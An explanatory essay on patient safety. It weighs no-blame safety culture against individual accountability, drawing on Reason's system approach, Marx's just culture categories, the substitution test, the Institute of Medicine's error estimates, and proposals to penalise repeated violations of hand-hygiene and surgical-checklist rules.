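# Balancing no-blame safety culture with individual accountability in patient safety

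## Blame, systems thinking and just culture

After an adverse event, meaning harm caused by care rather than by the patient's illness, a hospital has to learn what happened, which depends on the staff who were there talking freely. It also has to decide whether any of them should face consequences. Until the late 1990s, hospitals mostly looked for the clinician at fault. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report, *To Err Is Human*, helped turn the field towards a no-blame approach, in which hospitals review harm without punishing the individuals involved so that people report errors and the causes can be fixed. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost (2009), two leaders of the safety movement, proposed penalties for clinicians who keep breaking established safety rules. Just culture is a middle position in which hospitals protect staff who make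 honest mistakes, sanction reckless conduct, and define the difference before anything goes wrong.

### One error, explained twice

In a hypothetical case, a nurse on a surgical ward prepares a dose of heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, at three in the morning. The ward stocks two strengths, and she picks up a vial ten times stronger than the one the doctor prescribed. Hospital rules require a second nurse to check every heparin dose, so she shows the vial to a colleague, who looks, agrees and initials the chart. The patient bleeds heavily, needs a transfusion and goes home four days late.

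One explanation is that the two nurses were careless. The strength was on the label and the prescription was next to it, but neither nurse compared them. On this view, the hospital should warn and retrain both nurses and remind everyone else to read labels.

The systems explanation for the error starts a week earlier, when the pharmacy changed supplier and the strong vials began to arrive with the same blue cap as the weak ones. Both strengths went into one drawer. That night two nurses were covering a ward that needs four, because a director had cut the night rota in the spring, and a phone rang as the first nurse was reading the label. On this view, the next tired nurse will make the same mistake until somebody separates the vials and fills the rota.

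Nothing in either account is false. The second goes further back.

### Reason's models

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in hazardous industries, gave the two explanations their standard names, the person approach and the system approach, in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Followers of the person approach trace harm to forgetfulness, inattention or negligence in bedside staff, and they respond with discipline, retraining, posters and more procedures. Followers of the system approach expect people to err even in the best organisations. They treat errors as consequences of upstream conditions and investigate why the safeguards failed to stop them.

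Reason had two main objections to the person approach. First, the best people often make the worst mistakes, so removing the "bad" ones does not remove the danger. Second, mishaps recur in patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. He also noted that the approach serves managers, who have an obvious interest in keeping a person's unsafe act separate from any responsibility of the institution.

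Reason argues that nearly every adverse event combines active failures and latent conditions. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient, and their effect is usually immediate and short-lived. Taking the wrong vial and approving it without a proper check were both active failures. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that may lie dormant for years, such as the matching caps, the shared drawer and the understaffed rota. They arise from decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers. Reason adds that these decisions need not have been mistakes. Changing supplier, for example, may have saved money that the hospital spent well elsewhere. A latent condition can therefore help cause an adverse event without being anyone's fault.

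James Reason's Swiss cheese model describes how failures combine to cause harm. An organisation's layers of defence are like slices of cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Usually the next slice stops a hazard that gets through one, and the patient is harmed only when the holes momentarily line up. In the heparin case, the slices were the pharmacy's purchasing, the layout of the drawer, the nurse's reading of the label and the colleague's check. If any one of them had held, the patient would have received the right dose and probably nobody would have recorded anything.

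The Swiss cheese diagram spread quickly. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the safety expert Ronald Westrum told an American advisory committee in April 2000 that he had watched six conference speakers in a row show one. The model describes the causes of an incident, but a hospital that has used it still has to decide how to respond to the nurse involved.

### Just culture and its three categories

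Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", though admirers of the system approach still often took him for an advocate of one. A small share of unsafe acts are egregious, such as sabotage, substance abuse and reckless disregard of rules, and staff would find a blanket amnesty for these neither credible nor just. Front-line staff generally know who habitually bends the rules, and they lose faith in the disciplinary system when those colleagues go unpunished. They are also among the most likely victims of the rule-bending. Reason thought it equally wrong to punish every error whatever its origin. He wanted enough trust for people to volunteer safety information, and he wanted them to know which behaviour is unacceptable.

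He estimated from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless. The figure he later cited in support comes from aircraft maintenance, not hospitals.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who came from aviation safety, turned the idea into something hospitals could use. Reason had used the term "just culture" in 1997, although the American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* statement credits Marx with its first use, in 2001. Marx's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) has four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. By his 2007 PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had reduced them to the three that hospitals now teach.

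*Human error* is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. The usual response is to support the person and redesign whatever made the slip easy. *At-risk behaviour* is taking a shortcut without seeing the danger or while believing it is justified, as when a nurse skips the identity check because she knows her patient. Marx recommended coaching the person and changing the system that encourages the shortcut. *Reckless behaviour* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for which he accepted punishment. He compared it to drunk driving, in which the driver chooses to endanger others without intending to hurt them.

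Marx wanted managers to judge a worker's choice rather than its outcome. As an example of the opposite approach, he cited a points scheme for medication errors at Parkland Hospital in Dallas. A nurse received 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died, and could be dismissed for more than 55 points. A careful nurse could therefore lose her job over one fatal slip, while an intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed might receive only coaching.

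The categories are less clear in use than on paper. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short films of realistic incidents to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and patient representatives, and asked them to sort each behaviour into one of the three. Only 48.4% of the answers matched the classification the research team had agreed beforehand, while random guessing would match about a third. Agreement was highest for recklessness, at 67.4%. Because the reference answers were the team's own consensus, a mismatch does not prove a viewer wrong, but the results show that people who have read the same definitions can still classify the same behaviour differently.

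### The substitution test

One tool for drawing the line between blameless and blameworthy acts is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The question is whether someone with comparable training and experience, in the person's place, would probably have acted differently in the same circumstances, knowing only what people knew at the time. If not, blame serves no purpose. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

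The test is now official guidance in England, as the first of five sets of questions in NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025). A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team work through the questions together, but only after a review of the wider system has begun to raise concerns about one person.

In the heparin case as described, the reviewers ask whether peers with similar experience would have acted as the nurse did. This is unusually easy to answer, because a peer stood beside her, looked at the same vial and missed the same thing. If other nurses on the ward say they would have missed it too, the reviewers stop questioning her conduct and go back to the caps, the drawer and the rota, unless someone still suspects recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

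In another version of the case, the colleague was sitting at the desk, free to help, but the nurse wrote the colleague's initials on the chart herself instead of asking her. The vials, the phone call and the patient's bleed are the same.

1. Would peers have done the same? The other nurses say no. That does not settle the matter, because the reviewers must next ask whether she received the training her peers received, whether they have considered her background, and whether her supervision was up to standard. Reason's example of why this matters is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. He would have failed the substitution test, but he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him properly. Suppose the nurse's training and supervision were in order.
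2. Was there an agreed protocol, and was it workable? There was, and the colleague was a few steps away.
3. Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm? There is. She knew about the check and hid the fact that she had skipped it.

At this point the hospital turns to its misconduct rules, which may mean referring her to her professional regulator. Marx analysed a very similar act in his primer. A blood-bank technologist who disliked her supervisor forged another colleague's initials to avoid asking the supervisor for the second check. Marx classed this as reckless, although the right blood went out and nobody was hurt. If the reviewers had found no sign that the heparin nurse was reckless, they would have asked about her health and any mitigating circumstances before considering discipline.

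Now suppose that most nurses on this ward have signed for one another at night for years. Her peers admit that they would have done the same, and that answer sends the reviewers back to the system, even though her act is identical. That result is reasonable, because punishing one nurse for what twenty do is unfair and leaves the habit in place. The reviewers can still pursue recklessness. But because the benchmark is what peers do, the more common a bad practice is, the better it protects those who follow it. Somebody in charge has also allowed the practice to continue, and none of the five sets of questions is about that person.

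### Who answers, and for what

Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong and deserves censure. Accountability is broader and means having to explain one's actions and decisions and, where due, put things right or accept consequences. The nurse in the first version of the heparin case deserves no blame, but she still owes the hospital a prompt report and an honest account. Marx quoted a similar airline policy, under which staff who reported their own mistakes incurred no blame but those who failed to report remained open to discipline. He considered failing to report an error worse than making it.

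Accountability also has levels. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, distinguished individual, managerial and organisational accountability. In the heparin case, the nurse is accountable for how she read the label, the director for the rota, and whoever bought and stored the vials for how the drawer was stocked. The hospital as a whole is accountable to the patient for the harm. Marx similarly said that a surgeon is accountable for the quality of her choices and the organisation for the injury.

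Wachter retold a story about Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader at an American teaching hospital, who would call in a nurse after a serious error and ask whether she had done it on purpose. If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson said the fault was her own, because safe systems were her job. This was an admirable habit, but it depended on one leader's character, since no procedure required it.

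The tools give little help in judging managers because their designers had frontline staff in mind. Reason meant his decision tree for individual unsafe acts. NHS England's *A just culture guide*, the predecessor of the current tool, was designed to help managers discuss a member of staff, so it treats managers as the judges. The current tool's questions also work poorly for the director who cut the night rota. Other directors with the same budget may well have cut it too, in which case the inquiry into him ends at the first step. An agreed protocol may exist for nurse numbers, but there is none for most decisions about budgets and priorities. Judging whether he was reckless depends on whether anyone had warned him and whether a record of the warning survives. One of the few provisions aimed at managers is in another airline policy that Marx reproduced, under which anyone who knowingly gave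 a job to an untrained employee would be dismissed. Marx included that policy as an example of excessive punishment, chiefly because of how it treated honest errors.

### Fear of punishment and the cost of impunity

The argument for protecting staff is that they report more errors when they don't fear punishment. Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor and a founder of the American patient safety movement, told Congress that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2 to 3% of major errors, and he blamed the habit of punishing people for mistakes. Aviation offered a model. American pilots who promptly reported an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA could avoid a penalty from the regulator. According to Reason, the scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. British Airways promised its crews that discipline would be rare, and reports more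 than trebled between 1990 and 1995.

Those figures show that people will report problems when they feel safe, but they are weaker evidence that reporting prevents accidents. At British Airways the number of reports in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds in two years, although that is one airline with no comparison group. Reason also described a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from the workforce, but the accident rate did not fall significantly.

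The argument for consequences is that people may not follow safety rules that aren't enforced. Leape, who had argued before Congress against punishing error, complained to Wachter that doctors have no real incentive to follow safety procedures because nothing happens to those who ignore them. Wachter added that American hospitals had disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour but spared physicians, who could take their patients and the revenue elsewhere. Marx saw the effect of tolerance in the surgical time-out, the pause in which a team confirms the patient and the site before cutting. Hospitals had made it mandatory, but by 2007 he believed that compliance was slipping.

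Both arguments apply most strongly to at-risk behaviour. Marx reported that at one US airline more than half of maintenance mishaps involved a knowing breach of company policy, mostly through habits that the workforce had not recognised as dangerous. If Reason's 90% held for the same workforce, at least four in ten mishaps would have involved a deliberate breach and still been blameless. These are the breaches an organisation most needs to hear about, and it also needs them to stop. If it disciplines every breach, employees will report that they followed the procedure, and nobody will learn why the procedure failed. If it does nothing, the shortcut will become normal practice. Marx's solution is coaching, which depends on a manager noticing the shortcut and raising it before anyone is hurt. He warned that if a hospital declares a practice reckless and then takes no action, its employees will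 call its bluff.

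## The 1999 report on medical error and the turn to systems thinking

Before 1999, American patients sued doctors over errors, licensing boards disciplined nurses, and colleagues kept quiet. In the mid-1990s a doctor at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston ordered four times the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug for Betsy Lehman, a health reporter at the *Boston Globe*. Neither the nurses nor the pharmacy questioned the order, and the overdose killed her. Four years later the Massachusetts nursing board censured 18 nurses.

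Lawsuits were a poor way of finding the clinicians at fault. Researchers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed more than 30,000 patient records from 1984 at 51 New York hospitals. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Shining a light on medical errors*, Lucian Leape and his colleagues on that study found many malpractice claims against doctors who had done nothing wrong. The bigger problem they found was that many patients harmed by negligent care never filed a claim.

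### Leape's case against blame

Leape argued against this approach in *Error in Medicine*, published in December 1994. He called the prevailing method the perfectibility model because it assumed that clinicians would make no mistakes if hospitals trained and motivated them properly. It relied on training and punishment, and the everyday punishment was disapproval from peers. Doctors came to see an error as a failure of character, and Leape quoted a common reaction: "How can there be an error without negligence?" This belief gave doctors a strong reason to hide their mistakes, as did the fear of lawsuits. Leape cited research in which only half of trainee doctors had discussed their most significant mistake with a senior doctor.

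Leape's argument against the model came from psychology. People do most routine tasks automatically, and a slip happens when something diverts their attention at the wrong moment. Because slips are unintended, exhortation and punishment do little to prevent them. Like Reason, whose work he drew on, Leape focused on the conditions that make slips likely. When a nurse had given a drug to the wrong patient, he thought a supermarket-style bar code would probably do more good than another reminder to double-check.

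Leape's best evidence came from anaesthesia, where specialists had redesigned equipment and training. He estimated that the death rate was between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000 about a decade earlier and had fallen to less than one in 200,000 by 1994. The rate clearly fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the baseline is imprecise (the Institute of Medicine later gave two deaths per 10,000 for the early 1980s), and monitoring technology was improving at the same time. Leape also acknowledged individual fault, writing in one sentence that some injuries come from impaired or incompetent doctors and that hospitals need ways of identifying and correcting "egregious behaviors", but he proposed no method.

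### How the committee reached 44,000 to 98,000 deaths

*To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000) set out the findings of the Institute of Medicine committee that took up these ideas. The institute, which advises the US government, had released the report in November 1999 with an estimate that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Even the lower figure exceeded deaths from road accidents, breast cancer or AIDS. Congress began hearings within two weeks.

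The committee estimated the number of deaths, rather than counting them, by applying rates from the New York study and a similar study in Colorado and Utah to the 33.6 million admissions to US hospitals in 1997. The rates in the table are from Kohn and colleagues, and the second-to-last row shows the result of multiplying them out.

| | New York, 1984 | Colorado and Utah, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | more than 30,000 | 15,000 |
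| Admissions with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Adverse events that led to death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Adverse events judged preventable | 58% | 53% |
| Deaths implied for 33.6 million admissions | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
| Published estimate | 98,000 | 44,000 |

Only the New York column reproduces the published figure. The Colorado and Utah data would give 44,000 only if about 68% of the fatal events had been preventable, compared with 53% of all events. That is possible, but *How many deaths are due to medical error* (2000), which went back to the studies the committee had cited, could not determine how the committee reached 44,000. It confirmed the rates of adverse events but found much less support for the share that was preventable, since the original studies had not defined "preventable" or formally tested whether reviewers' judgements of it were reliable.

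Leape's 1994 paper had attributed 69% of the New York injuries to error, and using that share instead of 58% raises the upper estimate to about 117,000. The lower estimate is based on very few deaths. At the published rates, a sample of 15,000 admissions would contain only about 30 deaths from adverse events, preventable or not.

In July 2000 Clement McDonald and two colleagues in Indiana raised a different objection in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. California Healthline's *MEDICAL ERRORS I* reported that they called the numbers "highly exaggerated". Many of these patients were very ill, they argued, and some would have died whatever the hospital did. Counting the deaths that errors caused requires subtracting those that would have happened anyway, which nobody had done.

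Leape replied in the same issue, in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*. He argued that the Indiana group had estimated the background risk from patients whose records the New York team had chosen for close review. Death was one of the reasons for choosing a record, so the death rate in that group was bound to be high. If it had been the only reason, everyone in the comparison group would have been dead, and no error could have appeared to add to the toll. Leape also reviewed the deaths that the study had attributed to negligence, and reported that the error was a major factor in 86% of them and had tipped the balance in a severely ill patient in the other 14%.

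Leape had the stronger argument about the comparison group. But he conceded that the New York data could not provide the number McDonald wanted, and that reviewers who know a patient died are more likely to see a mistake. He thought missed cases more than made up for this bias, because clinicians never record many of their errors. He was also defending his own work, and the 86% came from his unpublished data.

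Later research did not settle how many patients die from medical error. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* described a 2001 study in which Rodney Hayward and other doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven Veterans Administration hospitals. They judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths but rated only 6% as probably or definitely preventable, and the national estimate came to between 5,000 and 15,000 deaths a year. *How Many Die From Medical Mistakes In U.S. Hospitals* (Allen, 2013) reported a much higher figure. Federal inspectors said in 2010 that bad hospital care contributed to 180,000 deaths a year among Medicare patients alone, though "contributed to" is a much looser test than "caused". *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues,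 2017) found published estimates ranging from 6% to 27% of all hospital deaths. Any of these figures would justify treating harm as a serious problem, but the 98,000 figure is best read as one extrapolation from New York in 1984.

### What the committee asked for

The committee declared it irresponsible to expect less than a 50% reduction in errors over five years. It gave no starting count of errors, and no national system could have supplied one, so nobody could properly check whether the goal was met.

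The Institute of Medicine committee observed that a single reporting system has trouble both holding hospitals to account and helping them learn, so it proposed two systems under separate management. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to state governments, which could investigate and impose fines, and the public would see the results of the analyses. Staff and hospitals would report near misses and minor harm voluntarily and in confidence, and the law would protect those reports from discovery in lawsuits.

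States already running mandatory schemes had shown how much such schemes depended on enforcement and money. Colorado received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, while New York received about 20,000 a year. These numbers reflect compliance more than hospital safety. Few states had the resources to look for patterns, so most officials handled reports case by case.

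The report supported individual accountability, though some readers took it as an argument for no blame. The committee said that blaming an individual does little to stop the next person making the same error, but added in the same paragraph that people must still be "vigilant and held responsible for their actions". Its recommendations were meant to "make errors costly to health care organizations and providers". It wanted licensing bodies to re-examine doctors and nurses periodically and to get better at identifying unsafe ones. It also wanted chief executives and boards held accountable for safety, and it opposed secrecy for errors that had seriously harmed a patient. It was vague about how to treat a competent clinician who knows a safety rule and keeps ignoring it.

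Some critics complained that an emphasis on systems would weaken accountability for doctors' performance, as Leape and Berwick (2005) noted in *Five Years After to Err is Human*. By 2007, Leape himself was listing effective accountability systems among the keys to safe care, in an interview that Bartolf (2007) described in *Lucian Leape Discusses Steps to Achieve Flawless Patient Care*.

### How learning reviews became official

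Congress acted on the confidential part of the plan but not the public part. Hospital risk managers had disliked compulsory reporting from the start, and Relias Media's *Mandatory reporting proposal is scaring risk managers* described their worry that lawyers would obtain the reports. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports and analyses of errors to specialist bodies called patient safety organizations. Courts and disciplinary boards generally cannot obtain this material or use it as evidence, with a narrow exception for criminal cases. The Act also forbids employers to punish staff for reporting in good faith. It does not protect the medical record, which a patient who sues can still obtain. Each state could still decide whether to make reporting mandatory, and many never did.

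In England, an expert group under Liam Donaldson, the government's chief medical officer, published *An Organisation with a Memory* in June 2000, while a public inquiry was still examining the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol. The group estimated that adverse events affected about one in ten hospital admissions, or some 850,000 a year. It argued that the National Health Service kept repeating its mistakes because it had no system for learning from them, and that a culture of blame encouraged staff to cover up errors. It proposed a national reporting scheme, which began collecting reports in 2003. Its targets were narrower than the American one and included ending deaths and paralysis from wrongly given spinal injections by the end of 2001, an outcome officials could count.

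Legal protection for investigations came much later. Since October 2023 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body has examined selected safety problems across England in what officials call a "safe space". Its investigators do not assign blame or liability. Disclosing what a witness told them can be an offence, although the High Court may order disclosure. Ministers had proposed letting approved hospitals run investigations on the same terms, but a parliamentary committee objected in 2018, partly because families might lose access to information. The final law protects only the national body, so a nurse who talks to her own hospital's reviewers has no comparable promise of confidentiality.

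Most reviews are local, and hospitals conduct them under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England published in August 2022. The previous framework required a full investigation of every serious incident. Trusts (the public bodies that run NHS hospitals) now choose to review the incidents they are likely to learn most from. Reviewers may not apportion blame, decide liability or rule on whether a death was preventable. Employers, professional regulators, coroners and the courts decide those questions. The *Being fair tool*, which includes a substitution test, links the reviews to those separate decisions.

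The separation lets staff describe a mistake without feeling that they are giving evidence against themselves. It also means that a learning review cannot end in a finding against anyone, however bad the facts. That requires a second process, and the people best placed to start it are often the managers whose own decisions are described in the first review. A family that wants to know whether a death was avoidable must also look elsewhere.

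### Harm since 1999

At the end of the five years, Leape and Karen Davis, president of the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, looked for the promised 50% reduction. They found nothing close to it, according to Relias Media's *Slow progress made in preventing medical errors*.

Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published the first careful test of the trend in 2010. They randomly selected ten hospitals in North Carolina, where hospitals had been unusually active in safety work, and took ten admissions from each hospital in every quarter from 2002 to 2007. Nurses searched the records for triggers (signs of possible harm), such as an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, and two doctors then judged each suspected harm. The nurses read the records in random order so that a gradual change in their reviewing habits would not look like a trend. The reviewers found 588 harms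 in 2,341 admissions, about 25 per 100, and judged 63% of them preventable.

The overall rate of harm did not change significantly. The best estimate was a fall of 1% a year, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to a 4% rise. Even a 6% fall every year would add up to only about a quarter over five years. For preventable harm, reviewers from outside the hospitals recorded a fall of about 8% a year, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while reviewers inside the hospitals found no significant change. Preventable harm may have fallen modestly, but the study was too small to confirm it.

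David Bates and colleagues reported in 2023 on 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals during 2018. At least one adverse event occurred in 23.6% of them. The reviewers judged fewer than a quarter of the 978 events preventable. Preventable events occurred in 6.8% of admissions, and preventable events that were serious or worse occurred in 1%. The reviewers considered one of seven deaths preventable. The 6.8% is close to the 6% average in a meta-analysis of 70 studies that *First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)* cited.

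The rise from 3.7% in New York in 1984 to 23.6% does not mean that hospitals have become six times more dangerous. The New York reviewers counted only injuries that prolonged a stay or left the patient disabled on discharge, and they worked from paper records. The drop in the preventable share, from 63% in North Carolina to 23% in Massachusetts, is also hard to interpret, because different doctors in different states judged which injuries were preventable.

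Repeated measurements by one organisation are a better guide, but they also disagree. The inspector general of the US health department found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. With fewer than 800 patients in each sample, the difference could easily be chance. A 2022 study by Noel Eldridge and colleagues found more progress, using records of about 245,000 patients from more than 3,000 hospitals. Between 2010 and 2019, adverse events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 discharges among heart attack patients and from 204 to 130 among those having major surgery. Rates also fell among pneumonia and heart failure patients. Among patients with other conditions, the unadjusted rate did not change. The researchers tracked 21 specific kinds of harm. Many were infections and drug reactions that hospitals had been working on, which may be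 why the researchers saw gains that a broader search missed.

These studies do not show what the turn away from blame achieved. They have no comparison group of hospitals that kept punishing staff as before, and the researchers did not measure how punitive each hospital was. Over the same years, hospitals also installed electronic prescribing, adopted infection checklists and faced new Medicare payment rules, any of which could explain a fall in harm. The flat results are not strong evidence against the no-blame approach either, since many hospitals may have announced it without changing how managers treated staff.

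### Do less punitive units report more?

The claim that fear keeps errors hidden is easier to test. Staff in the 1990s reported very little, as Leape had told Congress. Kohn and colleagues cited a study of five hospital units in which staff had reported the event for only three of 54 patients harmed by a drug. In a larger study, doctors, nurses and pharmacists reported 92 of 731 such events, and a computer search of the records found the rest. But fear is only one reason events go unreported. Staff also lack time or do not notice the event, as may have happened with some of those the computer found.

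In 1996 Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied the effect of leadership by surveying staff on eight units in two teaching hospitals where researchers were already tracking medication errors. She expected the best-run units to have the fewest errors, but detected errors were more common where nurses described their manager as a good coach and felt able to discuss mistakes. The number of detected errors varied about tenfold between units. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by openness, and his ranking closely matched the error counts. Edmondson concluded that all the units were making errors and that the open ones caught and reported more of them. Her interpretation is persuasive, though eight units is a very small sample and she had no independent count of the errors that the closed units missed.

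In 2009 Alison Hutchinson and colleagues compared reporting rates at 148 English hospitals with the results of the national staff survey. Hospitals where staff gave better accounts of safety culture and of how managers handled incidents filed more reports. The reporting rate had no apparent relation to the hospital's death rate. These findings are correlational, and good management may explain both the higher reporting and the happier staff. The findings support the view that staff report more where they feel safe, but do not establish that patients are safer as a result.

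Many staff still did not feel safe from blame. In 2018 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality pooled surveys from 630 hospitals that asked staff whether they felt that managers held their mistakes against them and kept them on file. On average only 47% of answers were positive, the lowest score for any aspect of safety culture in the survey.

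## Hand hygiene and the case for punishing repeated rule violations

In 2009, Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University, known for checklists that had reduced bloodstream infections, complained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors could ignore basic safety rules for years without consequence. Many hospital staff still feared punishment for honest mistakes at the time. Wachter and Pronovost's main example was hand hygiene, which means washing the hands or rubbing them with alcohol gel before and after contact with a patient.

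### The proposal

Staff at most American hospitals were cleaning their hands only 30% to 70% of the times they should have. Wachter wrote on The Health Care Blog (2009) that a rate above 80% was close to a miracle. When he asked people how they planned to improve, they said they were trying to fix the system. He thought they had mostly fixed it already, since there were gel dispensers every two feet and photographs on the walls of senior doctors cleaning their hands. His own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge summaries, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and nothing would happen. He asked Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who had landed a jet on the Hudson River that January, about a pilot who refused to do a pre-flight checklist. Sullenberger said the co-pilot would refuse to take off and the pilot would lose his job.

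Wachter and Pronovost did not want to punish slips. They were concerned with clinicians who keep ignoring a sensible rule after training and warnings. Most missed hand-cleaning is human error or at-risk behaviour in Marx's terms, and their question was what a hospital should do once coaching has failed. Wachter later listed six conditions that a hospital should meet before it starts imposing penalties:

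1. The safety problem is important.
2. There is strong evidence that following the practice reduces harm.
3. Clinicians have learned about the practice and the evidence for it.
4. The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected side effects.
5. Physicians understand which behaviours they will have to answer for.
6. The hospital has a fair and transparent way of auditing compliance.

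Under the proposed penalties described in Infection Control Today, clinicians who persistently failed to clean their hands would be retrained and lose the right to treat patients for a week, without pay. Surgeons who repeatedly skipped the time-out would be barred from the operating room for two weeks, also unpaid, and doctors who kept ignoring the checklist for inserting catheters would face a similar penalty. Neerukonda (2011) pointed out in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* that the penalties were to be the same for physicians, nurses and technicians, whoever employed them.

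The article also warned that if doctors kept answering every failure with "no blame", regulators and legislators would see this as "guild behavior" and impose cruder controls through the law and the payment system. By 2012 Medicare was preparing to penalise hospitals, but not individual doctors, for poor scores on safety and quality. Wachter observed that most of the pressure on doctors came from their own hospitals, which were passing on the pressure they faced.

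### Hand hygiene against the six conditions

The problem's importance is hard to dispute. Wachter and Pronovost cited an estimated 100,000 American deaths a year from infections that patients picked up during treatment. *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices* (Driver, Katz and colleagues, 2014) says strict infection control could prevent more than 100,000 hospital deaths a year, which would be about all the deaths in the first estimate. That is too high, because many infections come from bacteria the patient already carries, but even a small fraction of that number would satisfy the condition that the problem be important.

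The evidence that clean hands prevent infection is good, although little of it comes from controlled experiments. In the best-known study, Didier Pittet and colleagues at the University Hospital in Geneva raised hand hygiene compliance from 48% to 66% in the mid-1990s, and the share of patients with a hospital infection fell from 16.9% to 9.9%. The study had no comparison hospital, but hand gel is cheap and almost harmless, so a hospital does not need a randomised trial to justify requiring hand hygiene.

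Most clinicians have also been trained in hand hygiene. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville required its staff to train in it every year from 2004 to 2009. Talbot, Johnson and colleagues (2013) reported in *Sustained Improvement in Hand Hygiene Adherence* that the training, awareness events and monitoring of those years had produced only limited improvement, so ignorance was evidently not the main obstacle there.

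How easy it is to follow hand hygiene rules depends on the hospital. Wachter was generalising from places with plenty of gel. In *Understanding Healthcare Workers Self-Reported Practices, Knowledge and Attitude about Hand Hygiene*, a survey of staff in rural India, 73% blamed a lack of time, 71% an irregular water supply and 65% having nowhere to wash. Fewer (42%) blamed the lack of sanctions or rewards. Supply can be a problem in richer countries too. According to Infection Control Today's *Barriers to Hand Hygiene Include Availability of Products, Lack of Feedback* (2022), staff at three Illinois hospitals still named product availability as a barrier.

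Workload also affects compliance. *A Multifaceted Approach to the "Bare below the Elbow" Concept* summarises studies in Geneva that found more lapses in intensive care than on general medical wards, and more where patients needed many procedures. In one of these studies, compliance was 87% among general practitioners and 23% among anaesthetists. A hospital that set one pass mark for everybody would punish the anaesthetists first, even though their low scores partly reflect how often their job requires them to clean their hands.

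Staff also need to know what counts as a violation. The World Health Organization lists five moments for hand hygiene: before touching a patient, before a clean procedure, after a risk of contact with body fluids, after touching the patient and after touching the patient's surroundings. Vanderbilt taught all five, but its observers recorded only whether people cleaned their hands on entering and leaving the patient's area, because that was less obtrusive. They could therefore record a doctor as fully compliant even if she dressed a wound and then adjusted a catheter without cleaning her hands in between.

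Auditing is the condition that hospitals are least able to meet, because staff clean their hands more when someone is watching. In an intensive care unit in São Paulo, human observers recorded compliance of 56.3% in one phase and 64.7% in another. An electronic system that ran around the clock recorded 40.3% over 26,421 opportunities when no observer was present. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* attributed the gap to the effect of being watched. Night shifts may explain some of it, because the human observers were not there all day. A faulty sensor is a less likely explanation, because while observers were present the electronic figures were within six percentage points of theirs, lower in the first phase and higher in the second. The *WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care* still lists as an open question whether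 daytime audits represent evenings, nights and weekends.

Small samples also make individual scores unreliable. At its busiest, Vanderbilt's program collected 3,665 observations a month from 148 locations, or about 25 per location, spread across everyone who worked there. That is enough to judge a medical centre or, over several months, a ward, but far too few to judge one person. Suppose a doctor cleans her hands 85% of the time and an auditor watches her ten times. By chance alone, she will score 70% or lower in about 18% of such audits. A hospital that penalised everyone at or below that score would regularly punish good doctors.

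Hospitals can avoid this problem by penalising refusal instead of a low score. If a doctor refuses an observer's request to clean his hands, nobody needs to estimate his average compliance.

### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist is a list of safety checks that the team reads aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after they introduced it in eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of operations and complications from 11% to 7%, though they had compared each hospital only with its own earlier results. Driver and colleagues later cited a reduction of about 40% in deaths and complications when they chose practices for their survey on penalties.

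David Urbach and colleagues tested the checklist on a much larger scale in 2014, after Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. They compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each one adopted a checklist and the three months after, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The confidence interval for the odds of death ranged from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths.

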